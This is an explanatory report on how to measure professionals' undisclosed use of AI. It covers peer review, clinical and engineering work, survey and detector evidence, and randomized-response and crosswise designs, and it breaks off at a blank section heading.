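# Measuring undisclosed AI use in safety-critical professional work, including AI research

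## What counts as undisclosed AI use, and what a study should estimate

Undisclosed AI use is the use of artificial intelligence in professional work without telling people who are entitled to know, such as a client, an employer or an editor. The AI is usually a large language model (LLM), a system that produces text or code, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Someone who hides AI use from an employer has little reason to admit it to a researcher, so researchers estimate it indirectly, using surveys that protect the respondent, statistics on the finished text, or traces that the tools leave behind.

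A reviewer for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) agreed to judge papers without an LLM, then gave a paper to an LLM and pasted its answer into the review. The conference's organisers, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), reported in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that they had caught 506 reviewers who broke this promise, and warned that their method might find only the most careless. They did not know how many other reviewers had broken it and, because they did not judge the quality of the reviews, they did not know whether using an LLM had made them worse.

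### Why hidden use matters where errors are costly

Safety-critical work depends on second checks. If two checkers each miss one dangerous fault in ten, and their misses are independent, one fault in a hundred gets past both. If both ask the same model and accept its answer, that rate can rise to one in ten, and the two signatures on the form won't show that the checks weren't independent.

Software engineers have measured this effect directly. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI coding agents write a missile-launch decision program from a specification that human programmers had used in a 1986 experiment. They ran the 48 versions that passed a screening test on a million random inputs. At least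 two versions failed together on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Voting still cut the average number of failures by about two thirds, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. With independent failures, the 115 expected coincidences, spread over the 1,128 possible pairs of versions, would imply only about 0.3 failures for a group of three.

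The shared model is not the only cause of the joint failures. Ron and colleagues traced many of them to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and the human programmers of 1986 had also failed together. Consulting a different LLM doesn't help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. Errors coincided more often among more accurate models.

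Peer review offers evidence from people at work. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) counted the problems that two reviews of the same paper both raised, as a share of the problems in the shorter list. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), this overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. Across both years, pairs of reviews that a detector had flagged as LLM text overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs on the same paper. This comparison cannot establish that LLMs caused the rise, because reviewers who use them may differ in other ways, and the overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those unflagged reviewers may have used an LLM without leaving a trace in the text. To know how many independent opinions a paper received, an editor needs to know how many reviewers relied on an LLM, and no review form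 gives that number reliably.

Responsibility is a separate concern. Formally, AI use does not change who is responsible. *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, 2025) leaves the licensed engineer with "complete responsibility" however much the AI contributed, and requires records of what went into the work and what came out. People's own sense of responsibility varies more. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed ICML reviewers who had used an LLM, and 82.6% stood behind every substantive claim in their reviews. About one in six had therefore submitted a review they would not fully defend. Reviewers who had not used an LLM were not asked the question, so there is no baseline for comparison. Forecasters projecting how soon AI will take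 over AI research also need to know how much of that research it already does.

### Four quantities that pass for one

"Hidden AI use" can mean any use, use that a rule forbids, use that the person did not report, or reliance on the AI's output.

Even a study of "any use" has to define which uses count. ICML's ban exempted inadvertent use through web search and spelling checkers. If a study counted those, it would find that nearly everyone uses AI, and the estimate would provide very little information.

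Whether a use is forbidden depends on the rule in force. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) sets out two policies. The stricter one prohibited reviewers from asking an LLM to polish sentences they had already written, while the looser one allowed it. ICLR allowed it only if the reviewer disclosed it.

In *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) distinguish passive non-disclosure, where people do not mention using AI but admit it if asked, from active concealment, where they hide it even when asked. They gave 300 people imagined scenarios. For writing, school, work and social tasks, 72% would not have mentioned the AI and 54% would have hidden it under questioning, compared with 40% and 16% for a plain information search. These are stated intentions about imagined situations, so the percentages deserve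 little weight. The distinction is much more important for study design, because a direct question can detect passive non-disclosure but will mostly miss active concealment.

Reliance, the degree to which the result depends on the AI's output, can vary widely among people whose use is identical. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms next to suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. All the radiologists saw suggestions, but they differed in how far they relied on them. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

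A count of undisclosed AI use would treat carefully checked work and poorly checked work the same. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, a case considered by the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), describes an engineer who did both kinds of work on one job without telling the client about the AI. The engineer had an LLM draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and checked the draft closely against journal articles. The engineer also had an AI drafting tool produce plans for the site but gave them only a cursory review, and the plans lacked safety features that local regulations require. The board found no general duty to disclose AI use unless the contract imposed one, and it faulted the engineer for reviewing the plans poorly.

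The table below covers one month at an invented hospital with 100 clinicians. The hospital approves one LLM, bans all others, and asks clinicians to note any AI use in the patient's record. "Reliance" here means putting an LLM's output into the record without checking it. Reliance is a matter of degree, so other cut-offs are possible.

| What the clinicians did | Clinicians | Any use | Forbidden tool | Unreported | Reliance |
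|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used no LLM | 40 | – | – | – | – |
| Approved tool, noted, checked | 20 | 20 | – | – | – |
| Approved tool, noted, unchecked | 6 | 6 | – | – | 6 |
| Approved tool, not noted, checked | 18 | 18 | – | 18 | – |
| Banned tool, not noted, checked | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | – |
| Banned tool, not noted, unchecked | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 16 | 34 | 12 |

The four figures, 60%, 16%, 34% and 12%, are all correct, but they answer different questions. A patient-safety officer should care most about the 12 who did not check the output, and half of them used the approved tool and noted it as asked. Of the 34 who did not disclose their use, 28 had checked the output. Stricter enforcement of the disclosure rule would therefore reveal a lot of harmless work and miss half the risky work.

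### Writing down the estimand

Real surveys often report figures like these without stating what each is a share of. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) reports that 58% of employees intentionally use AI at work. It gives 57% as the share who hide their use and present AI work as their own, and 66% as the share who rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. The share who rely on AI at work can't be larger than the share who use it there, so the 66% is almost certainly a share of users, and the 57% probably is too. The 34 silent clinicians in the invented hospital could likewise be reported as 34% of the staff or 57% of the users.

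A study should write down its estimand, the exact quantity it aims to estimate, before collecting any data. For undisclosed AI use, the estimand needs to specify five things.

| Entry | What to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Whose work is in scope | Clinicians at the hospital |
| Unit | Whether to count people, documents, tasks or hours | Discharge letters |
| Period | When the use took place | March |
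| Kind of use | Which tools and which activities count | An LLM wrote at least one paragraph |
| Disclosure duty | Who was entitled to know, and under what rule | The hospital, which requires a note in the record |

The choice of unit can change the answer more than any measurement error. Suppose each of the 100 clinicians writes 40 letters in the month, and each of the 60 users writes six of theirs with an LLM. Then 60% of clinicians use an LLM, but only 360 of the 4,000 letters, or 9%, involve one. If each of those letters takes ten minutes, LLM-assisted writing takes up 60 of the hospital's 16,000 clinical hours, about 0.4%. Someone estimating how much work AI has taken over needs a figure closer to 0.4%. The period also matters. Over 20 working days, the 360 letters average 18 a day, so on an average day at most 18 of the 100 clinicians use an LLM.

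Guessing at the disclosure duty is especially risky for a study, because many institutions have left it vague. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosure policies at 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences. None of the four large societies behind many of these conferences specified in its policies which details an author should give. At the other 30 conferences, an author who didn't disclose AI use may have broken no rule, so a study that reports one rate of "undisclosed use" for all 65 mixes concealment with ordinary nondisclosure. Where the duty is unclear, researchers should set their own threshold and report it with the result.

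### Prevalence and the ways an estimate goes wrong

Suppose the hospital belongs to a network of many thousands of clinicians, and the prevalence of undisclosed use, meaning the share who used an LLM last month without reporting it, is 34%. A researcher directly asks a random sample of 400 of them whether they did so, and 88 (22%) admit it.

Bias is the gap between the true value and the average answer a method would give if researchers repeated it many times. If repeated surveys averaged 22% when the true value was 34%, the bias would be minus 12 percentage points. The standard error measures how much an estimate varies by chance, depending on who is sampled. Here it is √(0.22 × 0.78 / 400), or about 2.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors to each side, in this case from 18% to 26%. Without bias, 95 of every 100 intervals built this way would contain the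 true value, but this interval misses it. A larger sample does not correct the bias that arises when people lie about the subject. Asking 4,000 people would narrow the interval to between 20.7% and 23.3%, but its centre would be no closer to 34%.

Methods that sort documents make two further kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of documents made without AI that a detector flags. If it flags 5 of 500 letters written without AI, the rate is 1%. Recall is the share of documents made with AI that it flags. If it flags 40 of 50 letters written with AI, recall is 80%. If a detector with those rates checks 1,000 letters, 90 of them written with an LLM, it flags about 81, of which 9 are mistakes. The flagged share, 8.1%, is close to the true 9% only because the missed letters and the false alarms partly cancel.

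### Answers, texts and traces

The methods differ in what they observe. Direct questions, randomized response and list experiments rely on people's answers, so they can cover any kind of use, including use that leaves no trace in the text. Word-frequency estimators and document detectors analyze text, so they can detect use that nobody admits. They cannot detect use by a reviewer who had an LLM explain a paper and then wrote every word of the review alone. Planted marks and software logs record traces of contact with a tool, which are strong evidence about a narrow set of acts.

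All three approaches have been applied to the same ban on LLM use, at ICML 2026. Planted marks caught about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban, or a little under 5% of the reviewers. In the anonymous survey by Kim, Deng and colleagues, 22.5% of the reviewers who said they were under the ban admitted using an LLM. The same team also ran a sample of reviews through a commercial detector, which classed 52.2% of those on papers under the ban as human-written and the other 48% or so as AI-generated or mixed.

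The marks gave a low figure because they catch little beyond careless copying. The survey should have given a larger figure than the detector, because it counted any reviewer who had used an LLM even once, for any purpose, while the detector counted single reviews and judged only their wording. Instead, the survey's figure was less than half the detector's. The survey's standard error, about 1.5 points, is too small to explain the gap, and the reviewers it left out because the marks had caught them are too few to close it. Either reviewers under-reported even when anonymous, or the people who volunteered for the survey were unusually compliant, or the detector flagged many reviews for which no LLM had been used.

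## What professionals declare, and how far direct questions fall short

The ICML survey alone can't show how many reviewers hid their use of an LLM. People admit things more readily when they risk little by doing so, and direct questions differ greatly in how much risk they carry. An author's signed declaration goes to the editor who will decide on the paper. Someone who answers a colleague's letter about AI use risks embarrassment, but probably not losing the publication. An anonymous survey removes most of the risk if respondents believe it is anonymous, and a question about colleagues' AI use doesn't require respondents to admit their own.

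Reported AI use rises in roughly that order, from a few percent in signed declarations to 90% in a study that asked students about their peers. Only part of the rise is due to what survey researchers call sensitivity bias, the error that arises when people misreport because they fear how an answer will look or what consequences it may have for them, because the studies also asked different people about different uses.

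### Signed declarations and named enquiries

Since 2023 the JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, has required authors and reviewers to answer questions about their use of AI. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, reports the answers at 13 of its journals. Authors submitted 82,829 manuscripts between September 2023 and May 2025 and declared AI use on 2,257 of them, or 2.7%. The rate rose from 1.6% in the first month to 4.2% in the last. Authors most often gave language and editing as the reason (50.0%), compared with 11.8% for data analysis and 8.2% for drafting. Reviewers declared AI use less often, with the highest rate, 0.9%, at *JAMA Network Open*. The journals' guidance forbids reviewers from using AI, so those who declare it may be admitting that they broke the rules.

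The rise among authors could mean more use or more candour, because the declared rate depends on both:

declared rate = share of manuscripts made with AI × share of those whose authors declare it

A rate of 4.2% fits 6% use with 70% of users declaring it. It fits 42% use with 10% declaring it equally well.

*Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge* (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, 2026) describes a survey of just over 1,000 researchers for the publisher Springer Nature. Among respondents in medicine, 70% said they always disclosed AI use when submitting or publishing. If JAMA's authors were that candid, they would have used AI on at most 6% of their manuscripts in May 2025. Yet 69% of all respondents used AI at least occasionally in research or publishing. Some of that use, such as summarising other people's articles, falls outside JAMA's question about preparing manuscripts,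 but this is unlikely to explain most of the difference. Many respondents probably overstated how reliably they disclose.

Published papers contain even fewer declarations. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (2025), later published in *PNAS*, He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers from 2023 onwards for the names of AI tools or phrases about using them. They then used an LLM to separate passages acknowledging help with writing from those describing AI as part of the research itself. Only 76 papers, about 0.1%, acknowledged help with writing. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025.

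To estimate actual use, He and Bu applied a mixture estimator, which treats a collection of texts as a blend of human and LLM writing. They counted the adjectives in a group of abstracts and calculated which blend would make those counts most likely. For the first quarter of 2025, the estimated AI share was about 40 times the disclosure rate, or near 17%.

Three other checks on this estimate used a list of 110 words typical of LLMs, the rise in word frequencies beyond their 2021–2022 trend, and a commercial detector run on 30 abstracts a month. Their results correlated with the main estimate at 0.94, 0.98 and 0.66 respectively. Those correlations are good evidence that LLM writing increased but weak evidence about its level, because an estimate that was always double the true level would still correlate with it perfectly. The first two checks also depend on word frequencies, as the main method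 does, so they could share its errors.

The ratio of 40 to 1 is therefore imprecise, and part of it does not reflect concealment. About 30% of the journals had no AI policy when He and Bu first collected them, and the method cannot distinguish sentences that AI polished from sentences that it wrote. A declaration in a cover letter or submission form does not appear in the published paper. The way journals ask probably matters too. JAMA asked every author and got a disclosure rate of 4.2%, at about the time when the rate in published papers was 0.43%. JAMA's figure covers submissions in one field, so the comparison is rough. Having a policy seems to make little difference by itself, since about two thirds of the 76 disclosing papers came from journals with a policy and about 70% of all the journals had one. A publisher that has both declarations and manuscripts can compare them directly, as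 the American Association for Cancer Research has done with a detector.

Writing to authors by name can draw answers from those whose papers have no statement about AI. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026), a mathematician at Ghent University, checked for such statements in every new paper posted to the preprint server arXiv in two fields of mathematics during five days in September 2026. De Bie also set out to contact a set of authors personally, partly to confront them, politely, with their responsibility to report their methods. This is a good way to start a conversation, but it measures prevalence poorly because an author who had used AI without disclosing it would have to admit the omission, in writing, to someone in the same profession.

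### Surveys of authors and reviewers

Academic publishers ran most of the recent surveys. Wiley's *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* and Springer Nature's *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026) covered research work in general. Frontiers' *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025) covered peer review as well, and IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025) covered only peer review. The journal *Nature* polled its readers for *Scientists have a bad case of AI FOMO* (2026).

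| Survey | Date | Respondents | Response rate | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiley | August 2025 | 2,430 | Not announced | 84% use AI; 62% for research and publication tasks |
| Springer Nature | March 2026 | 10,480 | Not announced | Nearly 50% often use it for finding information and editing |
| Frontiers | May–June 2025 | 1,645 | Not announced | 53% of reviewers |
| IOP Publishing | August 2025 | 348 | 1.1% | 32% have used it in peer review |
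| Nature | 2026 | 1,907 | None possible (open poll) | 66% use it at least sometimes |

All these figures are far above the declared rates, but they measure different things. Wiley's 84% came from a broad question about any AI use. In an earlier *Nature* poll of 5,000 academics, 28% had used AI to edit a paper and about 8% to draft, translate or summarise one, according to Gavi's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?*. Respondents who had used AI on manuscripts often told *Nature* that they had not disclosed it (Library Learning Space, 2025). Answers vary widely even for peer review alone. IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, compared its 32% with 12% in a 2024 Wiley survey, and Frontiers found 53%.

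The low response rates are a bigger problem than the wording. IOP Publishing invited 30,570 authors and reviewers to respond, and 348 did. Of those, 113 had used AI in peer review and 235 had not. The usual 95% confidence interval, from about 28% to 37%, assumes that the 348 were a random sample, but they chose to reply. The true rate among everyone invited could be anywhere from 0.4%, if none of the 30,222 who did not reply had used AI, to 99.2%, if all of them had. Both extremes are implausible, but any narrower range depends on an assumption about the people who did not reply.

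That assumption could fail in either direction. Enthusiasts may be keener to fill in a survey about AI, which would push the figure up. Reviewers who had used generative AI to write reviews for IOP Publishing had a reason to ignore the invitation, which would push the figure down, because the publisher does not permit that use (Feetham-Walker, 2025, *How is AI used in peer review?*). Of the 113 who admitted using AI, 73 said they had put a finished review through a tool to improve its flow and grammar, and six said they had uploaded a whole paper and asked for a review. Milder uses may be that much more common, or they may just be easier to admit. *Nature* distributed its 2026 poll through its website, newsletter and social media, so it has no list of invited people from which to calculate a response rate.

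### Why people conceal, and why others just leave it out

Before running their experiment with imagined scenarios, Zhang and colleagues asked 180 LLM users whether they had ever kept their use secret, and 112 (62%) said they had. The question covered all their past use, including in private life, so the figure doesn't measure how common concealment is in professional work. Of the 125 cases that participants described, 37 involved embarrassment about the subject, such as a health problem, rather than about using an LLM. Work tasks made up 15% of the cases and academic writing 3%.

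In 77 cases, people clearly wanted to hide their use of the LLM itself. The most common reason was moral doubt (26 cases). One participant had used ChatGPT for a recommendation letter and felt like a fraud. In 15 cases people feared that others would think badly of their personality or attitude, and in eight that others would doubt their ability. One participant hid her use of ChatGPT for emails so that her boss would not think she was "too dumb to write an email".

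The follow-up experiment, which gave each scenario to 50 people, pointed more to the influence of other people's opinions. For work tasks, 68% would not have mentioned the LLM and 46% would have hidden it when asked. For academic writing, the figures were 70% and 50%, but the groups were too small to distinguish these from the work figures. Zhang and colleagues estimated that expected judgment by others accounted for about 89% of the difference between these tasks and a plain information search in hiding the LLM when asked, and 92% of the difference in not mentioning it. Participants' own disapproval had no clear effect, nor did age, self-esteem or the other personal traits in the study.

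Those percentages are less exact than they look. Participants stated their intention before rating other people's likely disapproval, so some may have been justifying their first answer. The model also fit the data poorly on one measure. A more striking result is that only 10% of those given a schoolwork scenario had moral doubts about it, while 70% thought others would find it unethical or inappropriate.

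Some of the disapproval people expect is real, which may limit how much more open they would become if colleagues' actual views were publicised. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) found that participants were willing to punish LLM use in the Money Burning Game, an experiment in which players can destroy other people's earnings. It also notes that participants could not stay silent about their use, as a professional usually can.

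Tougher rules may not help. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) points out that a penalty for false claims does not always lead writers to disclose, since some hide their AI use when they expect no one to detect it. Staiman, in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use*, describes a surge in requests to remove the signs of AI from manuscripts. Staiman runs a company that offers language services to authors and has trained more than 30,000 researchers in using AI. In Staiman's experience, researchers keep quiet mainly because they fear that an editor or reviewer will hold AI use against them.

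Plenty of non-disclosure is innocent. In an Oxford University Press survey, 74% of researchers were unclear about when they should disclose AI use (Heaton, 2026, *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence*), and nearly half of journal authors did not acknowledge the full extent of their use (Times Higher Education, 2026, *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals*). Some people make up their own rules, such as the early-career researcher who told Staiman that he doesn't disclose AI use on any task he could have done himself.

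Others may not know that they used AI, or may not count it. Microsoft has built its Copilot assistant into the search, email and word-processing software that many universities supply. A reader commenting on Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026), a news report about He and Bu's study, had dictated text to voice recognition software for years because of a disability. The reader considered this a form of AI but would have resented having it grouped with ChatGPT.

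People also misremember how much AI contributed to their work. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) describes authors who work out an argument in conversation with an AI, revise the draft heavily by hand, and later remember the AI's part as scaffolding they have since removed. Few people keep notes that would correct this memory.

Promising confidentiality does not prevent these innocent omissions, but better questions might. A respondent asked "Did you use AI?" has to decide what AI is and how much of it counts. A survey could instead ask whether, in the past week, the person had pasted a paragraph into a chatbot or accepted a sentence that their word processor had rewritten. The short period makes it easier to remember, and naming specific actions leaves less room for respondents to apply their own definitions.

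### Asking about colleagues

Researchers have long asked people what others do to get around embarrassment about their own behavior. For *Underreporting of AI use*, presented at a conference in April 2026, Ling, Kale and Imas asked 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago about their own AI use and that of their peers. About 60% said they used AI themselves, and about 90% thought their peers did. The researchers concluded that sensitivity bias, which they call social desirability bias, was a key cause of the gap.

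They had some support for this. They showed the result to a second group of 98 undergraduates and asked them to explain it. According to The Hechinger Report, these students wrote that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy or unable to do the coursework alone, and one mentioned the fear of expulsion. Imas, interviewed for Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), put the true figure close to 90%, partly from seeing ChatGPT open on laptops in class, but acknowledged that the researchers had no ground truth because they had no records of what students do on their computers.

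Suppose 60% of students in a survey say they use AI, while students estimate that 90% of their peers do. Very different levels of actual use could produce these answers. If 90 of every 100 students use AI, then 30 of those users deny it and the estimate of peers is correct. If only 60 use it and all of them admit it, students overestimate one another's use. Both errors could also occur together, for example if 75 use it and 15 of those users deny it.

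Students could plausibly overestimate their peers' AI use, because they notice when someone has a chatbot open but not when someone doesn't, so a few conspicuous users can make the habit look universal. One of the 98 students gave this explanation. Public health researchers have long found that students overestimate their peers' heavy drinking and drug use. The other students' explanations make concealment plausible, but they cannot show how much of the 30-point gap it accounts for, because those students were guessing about the same campus with the same limited view of it.

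The two percentages could differ even if every student were honest and well informed. According to The Hechinger Report, the 90% is the share of students who believed that the *average* student uses AI, so it does not estimate how many students use it. If 60% of students used AI and everyone knew it, all of them could truthfully say that the average student does, and the correct answers would be 60% and 100%. The University of Chicago describes the two percentages as estimates of the same statistic, which would be true if each student had instead reported on one classmate picked at random.

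The study's question about frequency is less affected by this problem. Students most often put their own use at zero to one day a week, while their median estimate for others was four to five days. That gap is hard to explain by wording alone, although comparing the most common answer with a median may exaggerate it. The comparison still can't separate students' concealment of their own use from their overestimation of others' use.

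Account records would best show how much of the gap is concealment. If a sample of students agreed to share their account histories, and 85% turned out to have used AI when only 60% had admitted it, concealment would explain most of the gap. However, students with something to hide may refuse to share their records, which would bias the sample.

A cheaper test randomly assigns students either an ordinary question or one that uses a chance device, so that researchers cannot tell what any individual answer means. More students should admit using AI under the protected version if they have been hiding it from the researchers, but the share should not change if they have been overestimating their peers' use. Imas warns that such devices work poorly when people do not want to admit something to themselves. Moral doubt was the most common reason in Zhang and colleagues' survey, so finding no change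 would not rule out concealment.

Researchers can also improve the question about peers. They can estimate prevalence by asking "How many of 100 students here use AI for coursework?" and discourage careless guesses with a small payment for accuracy. They can also ask each student how many of three randomly chosen classmates they have personally seen using AI for coursework. This gives a minimum, because it misses private use. If more classmates were seen using AI than admit to it, some of them have concealed their use.

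### When employers reward AI use

All of this assumes that people want to understate their AI use. In a workplace that expects employees to use AI, those who rarely use it may overstate their use. Imas predicts that the gap would then reverse, with people reporting more use for themselves than for their colleagues.

Professionals face pressure that could lead them to overstate their AI use. Nearly 60% of respondents to Nature's 2026 poll felt that they would be left behind if they did not use AI tools, though nearly half felt negatively about AI. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) describes a lecturer whose experiment with AI had failed and who would keep that from colleagues "in love with AI". Neither source measures how many people overstate their use, which would require comparing their answers with software logs.

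The gap between people's answers about themselves and about their peers also doesn't reliably show the direction of the bias. In a hypothetical firm of 100 employees, 50 use AI each week and say so, and another 20 falsely say they do. The survey reports 70%. If employees believe that 80% of their colleagues use AI, because management talks about it constantly, the gap looks just like the one at the University of Chicago. A researcher who interpreted it as concealment would raise an estimate that was already 20 points too high.

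The two pressures can act on the same person. Some respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* would tell colleagues about their AI use but not clients. An engineer might exaggerate their use to a manager who counts it in appraisals and say nothing to the customer who pays for the design. The engineer's survey answers would then depend on whether they imagine the manager or the customer reading them, so survey designers should state clearly who will see the answers. Exaggerating how often one uses AI is a separate error from exaggerating how much time it saves, and forecasts of AI research automation have to allow for both.

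## Randomized response and the crosswise model

A reviewer who broke a ban on LLMs may not trust that a survey is anonymous. Randomized response reduces the need for that trust by using a chance device, such as a coin flip, to hide what each answer means. A researcher who sees a reviewer's name and answer still can't tell whether that reviewer used an LLM, but can estimate how many in the group did.

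### Warner's design

In 1965 Warner, in *Randomized Response*, proposed handing each respondent a spinner to use out of the interviewer's sight. Two coin tosses work just as well for reviewers under ICML's ban. The reviewer tosses a coin twice in private and responds to one of two statements:

- After two heads: "I did not use an LLM on any of my reviews."
- After any other result: "I used an LLM on at least one of my reviews."

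The reviewer says "yes" if the statement is true and "no" if it is false, and never reveals the tosses. A "yes" can come from a user who got the second statement or from a non-user who got the first.

Let π be the share of reviewers who used an LLM, and p the chance of getting the statement that admits use, here 0.75. Users say "yes" with probability p and non-users with probability 1 − p, so the expected share of yes answers, λ, is

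λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)

Solving for π gives the estimator, with the observed yes rate in place of λ:

estimate of π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If 450 of 1,000 reviewers say "yes", the estimated share of AI users is (0.45 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5, or 40%. At that share, 400 users would give 300 "yes" answers and 600 non-users would give 150, for a total of 450.

The yes rate itself has variance λ(1 − λ)/n, where n is the number of respondents. Dividing by 2p − 1 to get the estimate divides the variance by the square of that number:

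variance = λ(1 − λ) / [n(2p − 1)²]

In the example, the variance is 0.00099, so the standard error is 3.1 percentage points. If everyone answered a direct question truthfully, it would be 1.5 points, so the coins reduce precision as much as losing three quarters of the sample would.

That is not worth it if people would have told the truth anyway. In this example, randomized response is more accurate once about 7% of users would lie to a direct question, provided that everyone follows the coin instructions. Warner made similar comparisons for 1,000 respondents and a true rate of 60%, using the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. When one in ten of those with the trait denied it under direct questioning, the error of randomized response with p = 0.7 was 40% of the direct question's. With p = 0.6 it was 162%, but doubling both samples, which reduces the variance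 and not the bias, lowered that to 84%. All these figures assume that the spinner makes everyone honest, which is why Warner called the gains "potential".

### How much an answer gives away

A "yes" is still evidence of use, because users give it with probability 0.75 and non-users with probability 0.25. Users are therefore three times as likely to say "yes", which is a likelihood ratio of 3. An editor who thought there was a 40% chance that a reviewer had used an LLM should raise that to 67% after hearing "yes" and lower it to 18% after hearing "no".

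Computer scientists measure this protection with a privacy parameter, epsilon (ε), the natural logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio any answer can produce. For the two coins it is ln 3, or about 1.10. Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, use the same measure for a watermark that estimates LLM use across many texts while revealing little about any one of them. A smaller epsilon gives better protection but a noisier estimate, as these figures show for 1,000 people and a true rate of 40%.

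| Chance p of the admitting statement | Likelihood ratio | ε | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 7.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.10 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 | 2.0 |
| 1 (direct question) | No limit | No limit | 1.5 |

Repeating a question weakens the protection. If a researcher asks a reviewer the same question twice, with fresh coin tosses, two yes answers have a combined likelihood ratio of 9. A monthly survey of the same clinicians would need a smaller epsilon each time.

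Forced response is a variant that many people find easier to follow, because it has only one statement. The respondent rolls a die in private, says "yes" on a one, says "no" on a six, and answers truthfully on anything else. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, give the general formula:

estimate of π = (λ − chance of a forced yes) / (1 − chance of a forced yes − chance of a forced no)

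If 40% of reviewers used an LLM, about 43.3% should say "yes", and (0.433 − 0.167) / 0.667 recovers the 40%. The standard error for 1,000 people is 2.4 points, smaller than with the coins, but the protection is weaker because users say "yes" five times in six and non-users once in six, a ratio of 5 and an epsilon of ln 5. An eight-sided die with two forced-yes faces and two forced-no faces has the same ratio as the coins, 3, and the same standard error, 3.1 points.

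### People who won't say yes

A reviewer who never used an LLM but rolls a one has to answer "yes" to a question about breaking the rules, and some refuse. Others who did use an LLM answer "no" whatever they roll, because they see that it is the safer answer.

If 10% of reviewers in the two-coin example always say "no", users and non-users alike, the yes rate falls from 45% to 40.5% and the estimate falls from 40% to 31%. If that 10% consists entirely of users, the estimate falls to 25%. If the true rate is only 5% and 10% of users and non-users alike always say "no", the estimate is −0.5%, which is impossible for a share of people.

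In nine experiments, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018), in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, found that respondents worried that others would interpret their innocent answers as admissions. Some of the resulting estimates were lower than those from direct questions, and some were negative, which John and colleagues called "nonsensical". The problem disappeared when the behavior was socially desirable or merely framed that way. A small change to the procedure, meant to ease the fear of misinterpretation, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Forced response is therefore riskier at a hospital that bans LLMs than at a software company that rewards using them, although the company's employees may exaggerate their use.

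### The crosswise model

In the crosswise model, which needs no coins or dice, the respondent reads a sensitive statement next to a harmless one whose frequency the researcher knows, and reports only whether both are true or both false, or just one is true. *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (Atsusaka and Stevenson, 2020) uses an example from a survey on corruption in Costa Rica, which paired willingness to bribe a police officer over a traffic ticket with "My mother was born in October, November, or December".

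For reviewers, statement A could be "I used an LLM on at least one of my reviews" and statement B "My mother was born in January, February or March". They choose between "both are true, or neither is true" and "exactly one is true". If 400 of 1,000 reviewers used an LLM and a quarter of all mothers were born in those months, the answers come out like this:

| | Mother born January–March | Mother born April–December |
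|---|---|---|
| Used an LLM | 100 say "both or neither" | 300 say "exactly one" |
| Did not use an LLM | 150 say "exactly one" | 450 say "both or neither" |

In all, 550 say "both or neither". Warner's formula applies unchanged, with λ as the share giving that answer and p as the frequency of the harmless statement. The estimate is (0.55 + 0.25 − 1) / (0.5 − 1) = 40%, again with a standard error of 3.1 points. The calculation requires the two statements to be statistically independent, so researchers often use a birthday for the harmless one.

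The crosswise model has a psychological advantage over methods that use coins or dice. With those methods, a nervous person picks "no" because it sounds like a denial. Neither crosswise answer sounds like a denial or a confession, and nobody has to say "yes" to something they didn't do.

An answer still reveals something about the respondent. Users say "exactly one" three times as often as non-users, so epsilon is ln 3, as with the coins. Atsusaka and Stevenson describe the protection as full in the sense that no answer proves anything. But someone who knows the mother's birthday can tell from the answer whether the respondent reported using AI. For the same reason, an employer should never use the respondent's own birth month, which is in the personnel file. A user who wants to hide their AI use can also give the answer that a non-user with the same mother would give.

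### Random answers and false admissions

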